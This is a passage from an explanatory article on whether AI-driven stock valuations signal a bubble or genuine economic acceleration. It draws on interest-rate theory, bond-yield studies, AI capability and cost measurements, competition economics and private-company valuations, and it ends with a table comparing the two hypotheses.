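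Comparing prices with forecasts can detect buyers who are counting on reselling at a higher price, but not buyers who sincerely expect too much. Overoptimistic buyers would cause a crash even though prices had no bubble component. Operating profits that repeatedly beat expectations would be stronger evidence of genuine acceleration than higher forecasts, because companies have already earned those profits.

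### What do interest rates imply about growth?

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a different test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Both responses push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the standard model,

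real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

where θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. If impatience is 1% and θ is one, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the real rate from 3% to 6%. People who feared that AI would kill them would also save less, so Chow and colleagues argued that rates should rise whether AI turns out well or badly. They took the low long-term rates of the time as evidence that markets expected neither outcome soon.

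Interest rates provide evidence that doesn't come from AI share prices. If shareholders are pricing in an acceleration of the whole economy, bond investors should expect it too. A boom in AI shares without a rise in long-term real rates would suggest either mania or profits taken from other companies and workers, with little extra growth overall.

Long-term real rates rose by about one percentage point in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. With θ equal to one, that would match an extra percentage point of expected growth a year, which is large for an economy but far short of explosive growth. Lamont instead concludes that higher rates strengthen the case for overvaluation. Either reading can be right, depending on whether expected dividend growth rises too. With dividends growing at 4%, a rise in the required return from 7% to 8% cuts a share's value from 33 to 25 times next year's dividend.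 If dividend growth also rises to 5%, the value stays at 33 times.

Rates can rise for other reasons, including inflation risk, government borrowing and the AI build-out itself. Strategists at TD Securities suggested in November that funding more AI investment by issuing shares could ease the pressure on long-term government bond yields. Companies would also borrow heavily in a mania, so we can't distinguish the two hypotheses from a rise in rates alone.

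*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a later paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, also complicates the test. It examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But yields could also fall because workers who fear for their jobs save more, or because the gains go mainly to a few wealthy shareholders. The 2026 rise is therefore compatible with genuine acceleration but is weak evidence for it.

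### Better AI and the profits from it

Direct measures of what AI can do are the evidence furthest removed from share prices. Genuine acceleration requires rapid progress, but rapid progress doesn't rule out mania, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Such feedback could make growth accelerate, although the estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals.

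The cost of using AI has also fallen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

Falling costs can help or hurt investors in AI. If competition forces AI companies to pass the whole saving on to customers, the volume they sell at a given quality must grow 13-fold a year to keep revenue constant. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) grew nearly 17-fold in a year, and spending by its largest corporate customers grew nearly sevenfold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that usage has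 so far grown faster than prices have fallen.

Even so, useful technology need not be profitable. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 to a customer and costs $20 to provide. A company without rivals could charge almost $100 and keep nearly $80. If several companies offer an equally good service, the price falls towards $20 and the customer keeps nearly all the benefit. The capability is the same in both cases, but the companies' fundamental value is much higher in the first. By mid-2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged about a sixth as much as leading American companies for models that performed nearly as well on several tests, according to *Portents Of Doom*.

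People who believed in railways and optical fibre were right that the technology would be important but wrong about who would profit from it. According to an opinion piece on Morningstar, the railway mania of the 19th century ruined thousands of investors but left countries with networks that they used for generations. The fibre built during the dot-com boom likewise carried the later internet, after many of its investors had lost their money.

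A race to build can consume the profits even if one company ends up dominant. If five companies each have an equal chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion, each can justify spending up to $200 billion, and together they may spend the full $1 trillion. The BIS's 2026 annual report, quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, similarly warned that competition among AI companies could push the industry's total return below zero. AI investors also have less to fall back on than the railways' creditors did, because much of the money goes into chips, which become obsolete far sooner than track or cable.

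### Private companies

Until recently, the most uncertain valuations were those of private companies, where the price tests don't work. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $157 billion, $300 billion, $500 billion and then about $852 billion in spring 2026. That is five observations in more than two years, while a monthly PSY test on a long record needs about 50 for a single regression. Drawing a smooth line between funding rounds wouldn't help, because it would create steady momentum that no market had produced.

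Start-up valuations also come from negotiations with a few investors, not from market trading, and some of those investors are suppliers who gain when the start-up spends more. A funding round at a lower valuation would be informative, but companies try to avoid one, so valuations may be slow to reflect bad news. For these companies, revenue, cash use and the terms of new financing are better evidence than changes in their valuations.

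### The evidence side by side

The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts. Evidence is most useful where the two predictions differ clearly.

| Evidence | Mania predicts | Genuine acceleration predicts | Latest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry run-ups | A crash, often after issuance and volatility rise | Prices that hold or keep rising | About half of past run-ups crashed; volatility and issuance rose in 2026 |
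| Share issuance | Companies of all kinds sell shares | Mainly companies with large building plans sell | The Magnificent Seven issued $276 billion net; most others still bought back shares |
| Inflows | Newcomers who count on resale | Newcomers possible, but they expect profits | Fund managers made their largest cut in technology since 2006 |
| Borrowing | Easy credit even for weak borrowers | More borrowing, backed by future cash flow | Large companies borrow heavily; neoclouds struggle to |
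| Revenue and spending | Spending keeps outrunning revenue | Revenue catches up after a delay | Cloud revenue up 39% to 103%; capital spending up 84% |
| Reported profits | Large paper gains on other AI companies | Growth in operating profit | Both, with paper gains 46% of Alphabet's first-quarter net income |
| Profit forecasts | Prices rise faster than forecasts | Prices follow upward revisions that prove correct | Earnings outpaced prices up to March 2026; forecasts exceed their 2000 peak |
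| Real interest rates | No clear change, or a rise from heavy borrowing | A rise as expected growth increases | Up about one percentage point in 2026 |
| AI capability | Progress possible, but profits disappoint | Fast progress that companies turn into profit | Fast progress and falling costs; lasting profits uncertain |
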